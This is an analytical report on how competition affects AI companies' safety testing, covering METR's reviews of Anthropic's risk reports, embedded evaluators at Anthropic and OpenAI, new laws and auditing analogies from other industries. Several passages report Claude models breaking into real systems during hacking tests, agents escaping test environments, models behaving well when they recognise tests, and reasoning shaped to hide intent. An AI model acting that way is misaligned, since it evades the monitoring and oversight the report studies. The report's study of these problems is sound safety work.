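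Over a longer period, the leaders have improved. In the first edition, in 2024, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got D+ or lower, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post quoting IEEE Spectrum. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that the next winter's edition covered eight companies and gave few grades above C. New laws and customers' questions may have encouraged companies to publish more, and a company can raise its grade by publishing what it already does. Different reviewers or assessment questions can also change a grade when the company has changed nothing.

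The overall grade covers much more than testing. For example, the panel considered the companies' growing military work, which has little bearing on how well they test for biological risks. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores aren't certifications of how safely individual models perform in use. The institute campaigns against the race to build more powerful AI, and it designed the index partly to counter competitive pressure by damaging the reputation of careless companies.

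The reviewers' finding most relevant to competition, based on their reading of company policies, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. It is less clear that testing itself got worse, since OpenAI took the lead in risk assessment by using a broader set of tests and more outside testers.

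### METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report

Ratings based on public documents can't show whether a company's private evidence supports its conclusions. METR had a chance to check this when it read the internal version of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). The report covers February to July, and one of its main subjects is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

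Anthropic argues that its models probably can't do much harm covertly, that the misalignment it knows about would do little damage, and that it is very unlikely to have overlooked severe misalignment. It adds that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of these cases, but it considers this only "somewhat likely" if a model were misaligned in almost every situation and nobody had noticed.

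*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low. METR based this mainly on the models' still-limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

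Limited capability, the reason METR gave, is a temporary protection, and it is becoming harder to measure. When METR tested Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. METR could not use these tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fit earlier trends and Anthropic had shared a little more evidence.

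Anthropic supports its claim about overlooked misalignment with four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an analysis of how it trained these models, and alignment tests. Suppose each would miss a badly misaligned model 30% of the time. If their failures were independent, all four would miss it less than 1% of the time. But if they fail for a shared reason, that figure could be close to 30%.

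A model that recognizes tests and behaves well during them could make the results misleading. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its risk report, and METR (2026) had raised the same problem in March, when it reviewed a report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Training can also make the evidence less reliable. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists lapses that Anthropic disclosed, including grading that put pressure on models' written reasoning. A model under such pressure may learn to write acceptable reasoning instead of revealing what it is doing.

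METR also concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. It based this conclusion on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, so outsiders can't judge how serious they were. Much of Anthropic's monitoring is asynchronous, meaning it examines a model's actions after they happen. It can reveal a pattern, but it may be too late to prevent the first harmful action.

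Another case shows that automated searches let a company check more past activity than people could read, but can still miss something important. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests that an evaluation partner had mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed some transcripts that also involved internet access, and Anthropic discovered the fourth incident, from January, only in August, while assembling material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

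METR described its review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal report. For a similar review in October 2025, METR had obtained extra evidence from Anthropic in writing and in conversation. Anthropic could have vetoed the 2026 review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not change their conclusions.

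Some of the weakness METR found may have scientific rather than commercial causes. Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled ways to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. She thinks companies' claims are too imprecise to verify, and wants far more published evidence before people talk of auditing it. A company without rivals would have the same scientific problem, but it could wait for better methods before building a more capable model.

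### The evidence that Anthropic removed

In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 speeding up AI research was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

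By November, METR and Anthropic disagreed about the early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models of mid-July, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public report had put the speedup in its research at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, Anthropic admitted in the private version that the true figure might plausibly be higher, and one indicator in that version implied a factor of 1.97.

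Readers can't properly check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company itself names competition as the reason for disclosing less. It may also want to avoid speeding up a dangerous race, but both reasons depend on it having rivals.

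Redaction can weaken safety work at other companies too. Cotra notes that competitors face social and legal barriers to sharing detailed information privately, so they mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public reports. If Anthropic removes the details of a monitoring method along with its commercial secrets, OpenAI can't copy the method.

### Four tests of company testing

Published frameworks and, increasingly, laws require AI companies to test their models. But the companies still have a lot of freedom to decide what to test and report. OpenAI, for example, decided that GPT-4.1 needed no report, and it dropped its persuasion tests.

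Testing capacity is harder to judge from outside, but METR's work on Mythos 5 gives some idea of the limits. METR used a minimal set of tasks to get a quick answer, and wrote that a more confident assessment would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. It didn't attribute the hurry to a rival's launch.

AI safety testing is less independent than the testing of other products. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that AI safety claims still depend on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose. It proposes that a federal body assign auditors to companies, so that auditors needn't please one client to get the next job. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) praises outside testing, but the conflict remains because OpenAI invites the testers.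 METR's willingness to criticize Anthropic in public shows that a reviewer chosen by a company can be blunt, but the company can choose a gentler one next time.

Bad test results sometimes lead a company to delay or shelve a release. OpenAI shelved an Astra launch in October 2026 after the model failed its safety tests. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's list of costly safety decisions, which includes delaying Mythos. In both cases the company's own managers made the decision.

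### Competition, automation or harder models

The case that competition shortened testing rests mainly on timing and on what testers said. OpenAI cut its testing time while Google, Meta and xAI were catching up, and City AM connects the two. Automation explains part of the cut, probably the part that mattered least for safety. By 2026 there was also good evidence that models were becoming too capable for the tests. The August Risk Report says that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had reached their limit, and METR had the same difficulty with Mythos 5. Once a model solves nearly every task, more hours on the same tasks reveal little, and somebody has to write harder ones.

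These causes can reinforce each other. Automation makes old tests easy to run, so a company may be tempted to treat a high number of completed tests as thorough work. Writing new tests takes experts and time, and a company that fears a rival's launch has less time for it. Company records could help distinguish the causes, because each leaves a somewhat different pattern in them.

| Record | If competition is the main cause | If automation is the main cause | If models are outgrowing the tests |
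|---|---|---|---|
| Days of testing before release | Fall most when a rival is about to launch | Fall steadily, whatever rivals do | Stay level or rise |
| Expert hours spent on open-ended probing | Fall | Stay level, because machines take over routine work | Stay level or rise |
| Share of tests on which the model reaches the maximum score | No clear change | No clear change | Rises |
| Serious problems found only after release | Rise | Stay level or fall | Rise |

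A developer could publish most of these figures without giving much help to attackers or competitors. For each release, it could report the dates of testing, the hours people spent testing, the number of tests that had become too easy for the model, and the changes it made after testing ended. It could also list every release that was blocked or delayed because of a test result, and the length of each delay. A company that never delays a release may have safe models or weak tests, so this list would be hard to interpret without the testing hours and the problems found later.

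## Safety work that grew while competition continued

Some safety work grew during 2025 and 2026, which suggests that competition did not weaken it everywhere. Britain's testing institute built harder tests and published new American models' results on them. California and the European Union gave legal force to companies' safety policies, and Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices. But many of the changes in late 2026 were agreements and deadlines, which take far less effort than testing a model.

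### Britain's testing institute

ABC News reported in November 2026 that Britain spends about eight times as much on its AI Security Institute as the United States spends on its own center. In 2025 the institute said it had £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. The ratio may exaggerate the gap, because the National Security Agency now takes part in American testing and doesn't publish what it spends on this. The ratio also compares budgets at a single moment, so it doesn't show that the British institute grew.

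The institute's tests are better evidence of growth. On December 1, 2026, it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network that testers let a model attack. Zero Energy imitates a company with hardened defenses, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in. Both OpenAI models took it over without human help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The conditions favored the models because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

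In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. By December the institute had results from a much harder network, so its testers were keeping up with the models while METR and Anthropic were running out of difficult tasks, though the institute will soon need a harder network again.

The report assesses new American models, while the American center has publicly assessed only Chinese models by name since its 2025 renaming. This weakens the case that the center must stay silent about American models to maintain secrecy, since the British institute apparently managed to publish how far a model got without giving attackers instructions.

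The institute's effect on releases is less clear. Its December result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models, but OpenAI had confirmed Astra's rating three months earlier. No British law requires developers to submit models or lets the institute block them. Developers do credit the institute in their own documentation with finding vulnerabilities. This is better evidence of an effect, because it suggests that companies learned about flaws they had missed.

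Britain also has less to lose from careful testing than the United States does. Google DeepMind is in London, but most companies that a demanding test might delay are American, and British banks and agencies benefit from early warning of what new models can attack. The institute therefore shows that a government can expand testing during a race, but not that the leading country would do so as willingly.

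### Laws behind the frameworks

Until recently, a company that broke its own safety policy risked little more than embarrassment. Three laws have begun to change this.

| Law | When it applies | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Similar, with incident reports due within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
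| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The size of the fines matters because a company may decide that breaking a rule is cheaper than losing ground to a rival. A company with $50 billion in annual sales could be fined up to $1.5 billion in Europe. California's maximum fine for one violation equals about ten minutes of that company's sales.

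SB 53 also lets each company decide what its framework says and change it later, as long as the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. California can punish a developer for ignoring its framework or misleading the public, but not for openly choosing a weaker framework. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after the law took effect, and nothing in the law prevented it from doing so.

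The European Commission has broader powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their sale, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, so the first major case may depend on whether the law applies at all.

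These laws should withstand competition better than voluntary promises, because a company that obeys them doesn't fall behind rivals selling in the same market. That advantage disappears if regulators don't enforce the laws, because a company that complies is then doing work its rivals skip.

### A second set of documents

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is one response to these laws. In December 2025 Anthropic also published a compliance framework for California, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

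OpenAI's legal document covers some risks that its Preparedness Framework doesn't, including harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in elections. In 2025, OpenAI had stopped testing models for persuasion before releasing them, so the law restored the subject, at least in writing. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it, so the law expanded the document more than the testing. The section on incidents describes more concrete work, because staff must investigate each incident, decide whether the law requires a report and file any required report on time.

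OpenAI describes its legal document as meeting "baseline" requirements and keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond them. The Framework contains the rule that OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards. A drawback of keeping two documents is that OpenAI could probably weaken this rule without breaking the law, although violating the rule while still advertising it might count as misleading the public in California. But if every promise were legally binding, companies would have a strong reason to promise only the minimum.

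### METR inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators used to get access mainly to finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. Apollo would benefit from contracts for this work, but its argument is sound, because a test of the final model can't reveal what an earlier version did inside the company.

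In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving evaluators this kind of access and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). This gives METR more independence than it had when it reviewed Anthropic's evidence on misalignment, because Anthropic could have vetoed that review.

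METR's work at Anthropic had expanded before the announcement. METR's *Updates* records that one staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the company's internal monitoring to find weaknesses. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and held about fifteen interviews. The work grew from three person-weeks to more than 27, but the tasks were different, so its depth may not have grown as much.

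In the longer project, METR made a finding that outsiders could not have reached alone. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and said it would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one. The report led some people in the field to call for regulation of AI that builds better AI, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

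Anthropic redacted some evidence, but METR had the right to disclose that it was missing and whether the findings depended on it, so readers at least know which conclusions they can't check.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't restrain Anthropic because it is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that hosts some of those employees. Its blunt public reviews are evidence that these ties don't keep it quiet. The objection about authority is stronger. A bank supervisor can legally compel a bank to provide information or make changes, whereas METR can only publish, and only while Anthropic gives it access.

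### Who pays the evaluators

METR takes no payment from developers for its assessments, although it accepts free use of their models. Donors committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to mid-August 2026, roughly seven times the American testing center's annual budget. They may spread that money over several years, but it gives METR the means to refuse a developer's terms. Most of that period came before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the incident can't explain all of the growth.

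In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each say they expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture and has said that pooled or government funding would be better.

Anthropic wrote a month later that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially. Even if Accenture received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of its sales, so Accenture as a whole could afford to lose the contract. The managers of Faculty, the Accenture business leading the work, might worry more about losing it. Accenture also earns money by helping other companies adopt AI, which gives it a reason to avoid findings that would frighten those customers.

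### OpenAI's four assessors

On September 12, Sam Altman responded to Anthropic's pledge by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access". This gives some support to Amodei's view that responsible companies lead their rivals to improve. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out four agreements considerably narrower than Altman's promise.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Important limits |
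|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to escape control and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI must confirm what employees say, or Apollo must establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
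| Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's project is the largest of these with published terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, or about 100 person-weeks if all six work full-time. Transluce will have six weeks, starting in early December.

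OpenAI can request redactions and ask assessors to delay publication. A delay gives the company time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it. But if the report comes out after OpenAI has replaced the model, it can't affect the decision to release that model.

Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal chat. Apollo's staff need to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak with others, that no standards exist for this kind of work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

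In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the agreements may satisfy the White House accord but not Altman's pledge. He still welcomes them because OpenAI signed them voluntarily and they improve on its practice a year earlier. In November 2025, OpenAI described contracts that required testers to get its written approval before publishing anything. Transluce now has editorial control of its report, and Apollo says OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. Both can explain publicly how the restrictions affected their conclusions.

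The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious limit on Transluce's work. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise before release, Transluce's public report will leave them out. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has the final say on safety decisions. The committee could still stop a model over a bad finding, but outsiders might never learn that it had.

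### The accord's deadlines

Both companies connect their evaluators to the voluntary White House accord of September 29, 2026. On December 3, the White House gave the six signatories until December 31 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

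Each company must hire an auditor a month before the standards are due, so it could choose one without knowing exactly what the auditor will need to check. A company that already has a safety team, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, might also meet that deadline without adding staff.

It is also unclear who will check that the companies comply. Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing", and as of early November his administration had not said how it would monitor them, ABC News reported. The government's testing center would be an obvious candidate, but it has about $10 million a year and no permanent director.

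The Federation of American Scientists doubts that federal agencies will remain neutral enough to do this work alone, because recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced their independence. It proposes that the government accredit private auditors and pay them through fees from companies that opt in. Under the accord, a company can apparently hire whichever auditor it likes. The public would learn more about the accord from the auditors' names, their powers and the consequences of a failed audit than from an announcement that all six companies met the deadline.

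### Amodei's pacing plan

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower AI development across the industry. Less than two months earlier, more than 1,100 AI company employees had asked for tools to slow development. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call. In November Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. It would let the government block risky training, and it might make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

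Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that companies bend regulation to serve themselves, for example by making it too expensive for newcomers to compete. The charge is plausible for the mandatory tests. If they cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a startup with $100 million would spend half. An exemption for small developers would solve much of this problem.

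The charge fits the waiting period less well, because the wait would mainly delay whichever company had the strongest model, and its rivals could use the time to catch up.

Anthropic's lobbying is a better test of its intentions than Amodei's essays. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic promised to revise the wording on state laws. Amodei's November plan was stricter than the leaked draft, so it matters which of the two Anthropic now asks Congress to pass.

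The companies' actions are stronger evidence than their leaders' endorsements. Cotra notes that after the summer's incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety, though no law or agreement bound their rivals to do the same.

### Capacity and promises

| Case | What had grown by early December 2026 | What was still a promise |
|---|---|---|
| British institute | Harder tests, with published results on new models | Any power to stop a release |
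| State and EU laws | Legal duties, compliance documents and the EU's powers | Large fines or a blocked model |
| METR at Anthropic | Time on site, access and freedom to publish | Lasting access that Anthropic can't withdraw |
| OpenAI's assessors | Signed agreements with better publication terms | Most of the assessments and reports |
| White House accord | Deadlines | Common standards and a way to check compliance |
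| Pacing proposals | Support from rival executives | A law |

Alarm over the Hugging Face attack probably explains the last three rows and the wider access METR received in October. Amodei and Altman made their pledges within two months of OpenAI's disclosure, and the accord followed two weeks later. The British institute, which dates from 2023, and California's law, signed in September 2025, came before the attack. Companies can't cut the institute's budget or repeal the law by themselves, so both should last longer if public attention moves elsewhere.

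Political support also depends on what a test measures. Governments want to know which models can break into networks because they need to defend their own and may want to attack others'. Even officials who dislike regulation therefore support tests for hacking, but not tests for manipulation. Testing for hacking has grown in both Britain and America.

Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details. Transluce has promised to publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If OpenAI refuses fewer requests as the alarm fades, its openness probably has more lasting causes than the events of one summer.

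## Evidence from other industries

Every leading AI company has rivals, so researchers can better measure the effect of competition in industries where thousands of firms do the same job under the same rules and only some have competitors nearby. They have found that competition can make safety checks less honest, especially when businesses choose and pay whoever checks them. But it doesn't always do so, and inquiries into accidents at NASA and Boeing describe other pressures that can weaken a safety office.

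### Car inspections in New York

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions. The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail. Drivers are 11% less likely to return the next year to a garage that failed their car, and they may take their repair work elsewhere too.

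Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analyzed 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. They counted each station's competitors within 0.2 miles and controlled for neighborhood and each car's model, age and mileage. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so one more competitor led a station to pass about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The first competitor had roughly three times the average effect.

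Stations in crowded areas might pass more cars for other reasons, such as mechanics learning tricks from their neighbors. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at 442 stations that test only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, and have no customers to lose. Those stations didn't pass more cars when they had more neighbors.

Differences between older and newer cars provided another test of whether competition encouraged garages to cheat. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, but this also resets indicators that show whether the car has run long enough to detect a fault. Cars up to model year 2000 can take the test with two indicators unset, while newer cars can have only one, which makes this kind of cheating harder. Competition raised the pass rate for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones. New stations, which needed to win customers, also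 responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones.

Nobody assigned garages to locations at random, but it is hard to think of another explanation that fits all these patterns. The size of the effect probably doesn't transfer to AI, because an emissions test has a right answer and most AI safety tests don't. A lenient AI evaluator could choose easier questions or spend less time drawing out a model's abilities without falsifying anything, and outsiders would find this harder to detect than a fraudulent pass. But an evaluator such as METR has only a few clients and publishes much of its reasoning, so other experts can criticize it.

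Car manufacturers have cheated on emissions tests too. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes models, based partly on cars' actual emissions, in which fierce competition leads to more cheating. Volkswagen installed devices designed to detect when a car was being tested and change how it ran. An AI model that recognizes tests causes a similar problem, though its developer may not have intended it.

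### A third credit rating agency

Companies that borrow by selling bonds pay rating agencies to grade how likely they are to repay. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated this business until a smaller agency, Fitch, expanded. Fitch's share of ratings in the typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew faster in some industries than others.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study how the two older agencies responded. Their data cover 1995 to 2006 and include about 19,600 yearly ratings of companies and 1.1 million ratings of individual bonds. When Fitch's share rose by 14 percentage points, a typical difference in the data, about one company in five received a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A-minus.

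Ratings also became less informative. Low-rated companies were 7.7 times as likely as high-rated ones to default within three years where Fitch had a small market share, but only 2.2 times as likely where its share was large.

Becker and Milbourn argue that a rating agency protects its reputation because it expects to profit from it later, and that competition reduces those future profits. Reputation is already a weak safeguard in credit rating because an agency may rate a bond 10 or 20 years before it matures. The problem could be worse for catastrophic AI risks. An evaluator that underestimates a rare danger may look competent for years, and a disaster could do enormous harm before anyone discovers the mistake.

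The credit rating result is less secure than the emissions result. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company with itself over time and accounted for its finances, the effect fell to about one company in nine and was only marginally significant. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. For example, Fitch might have grown fastest in industries that were becoming safer for reasons missing from the data.

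Becker and Milbourn had tried to rule out such explanations. They found that Fitch's growth was unrelated to several measures of industry profits, and that companies' accounts predicted defaults just as well where Fitch was strong as where it was weak. The two papers leave the cause in dispute.

Evidence on how competition affects governments' credit ratings is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after another competitor, DBRS, did. Pressure from regulators weakened the agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

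### Competition that did little harm

Competition seems to have made the ratings of insurance companies more informative. Becker and Milbourn cite a 2008 study by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, who found this improvement when S&P entered a market that A.M. Best had served alone. Becker and Milbourn also cite evidence that competition improves the work of stock analysts, who predict companies' performance for investors.

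Becker and Milbourn suggest two differences that could explain the better results for stock analysts. Investors pay for the analysts' work, if only indirectly, so an analyst gains little by flattering a company. Analysts also make short-term predictions, so investors soon learn who was right. Most tests of catastrophic AI risk meet neither condition.

Bennett and colleagues describe earlier research by Snyder, one of their coauthors, on nonprofit liver transplant centers that exaggerated how sick their patients were to move them up the waiting list. Centers with more competitors did this more. The practice made little difference to patients' health overall because the exaggerations largely canceled out. Competition for clients or prestige could likewise influence nonprofit AI evaluators.

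Managers can also raise profits by taking safety seriously. MIT Sloan Management Review (2024) describes how Paul O'Neill, as head of the aluminum company Alcoa, set a goal of zero injuries at its 342 facilities. To prevent injuries, managers had to understand and control the manufacturing process, which also cut costs and improved quality. Earnings per share rose by more than 600% in six years.

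Alcoa is one successful company, and safety was surely not the only reason for its profits. The argument also depends on accidents and defective products having the same causes, which is more likely to be true of an AI model's everyday mistakes than of its misuse.

### Auditors of polluting factories in Gujarat

Highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat must hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certification every two years, and could lose it for filing a false report. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, less than it would usually cost to take all the measurements. Some auditors were apparently reporting readings they had never taken.

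Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial of a different system. They randomly placed about half of 473 factories in the new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee averaging 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
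- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory met the pollution standard. The new system reduced false reports by 80%, to about 6% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring better auditors.

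The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences among factories. The dirtiest factories improved most. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity and tended to reserve the harshest penalties for the worst offenders.

This is the strongest of these studies because the researchers chose at random which factories changed systems. The trial tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes support one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, for example, an auditor would benefit from a reputation for leniency even if engineers checked some of the readings. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe.

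The voluntary White House accord on AI is closer to Gujarat's old system, since each company will apparently hire its own auditor. But copying Gujarat's new payment system might achieve less in AI, because an honest report changes a company's behavior only if a bad result has consequences, and no US agency has a standing power to block a model for failing an audit.

### Injuries and earnings targets

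Investors can put pressure on a company even if its competitors do nothing. Analysts forecast companies' profits, and a company's shares can fall sharply if it misses a forecast by a penny. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared workplace injuries at companies that just met these forecasts with injuries at companies that missed or comfortably beat them, using data on 868 companies from 2002 to 2011.

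About one worker in 24 was injured at companies that just met the forecast, compared with one in 27 elsewhere, a difference of about 12%, according to OHS Insider. Among the companies that just met it, injuries were more common at those that had cut optional spending, which can include safety training, and at those whose employees had produced more, perhaps by working faster or longer.

Caskey and Ozel report in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) that the link between earnings pressure and worker injuries was weaker in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries raised a company's compensation costs more, and at companies with many government contracts. Unions negotiate and enforce safety measures, and governments often refuse contracts to companies with poor safety records. These differences suggest that managers neglect safety less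 when they face the cost of an injury sooner.

Investor attention isn't always harmful. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts followed, particularly in industries with few unions. Managers also discussed safety more often on earnings calls with more analysts. Analysts can expose poor safety practices even while their forecasts tempt managers to cut corners to reach a target.

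For AI companies, this research is useful mainly for separating pressure from investors from pressure from rivals. Researchers could check whether testing time falls before a company reports its earnings, even when no competitor is about to launch a model. Unlike workplace injuries, AI catastrophes are not frequent enough to count, so researchers would have to measure precautions instead.

### NASA's safety offices before the Columbia disaster

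On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

Congress required NASA to have separate safety offices after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, but the offices got their money from the programs they were supposed to oversee. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and safety work still depended on other programs for money.

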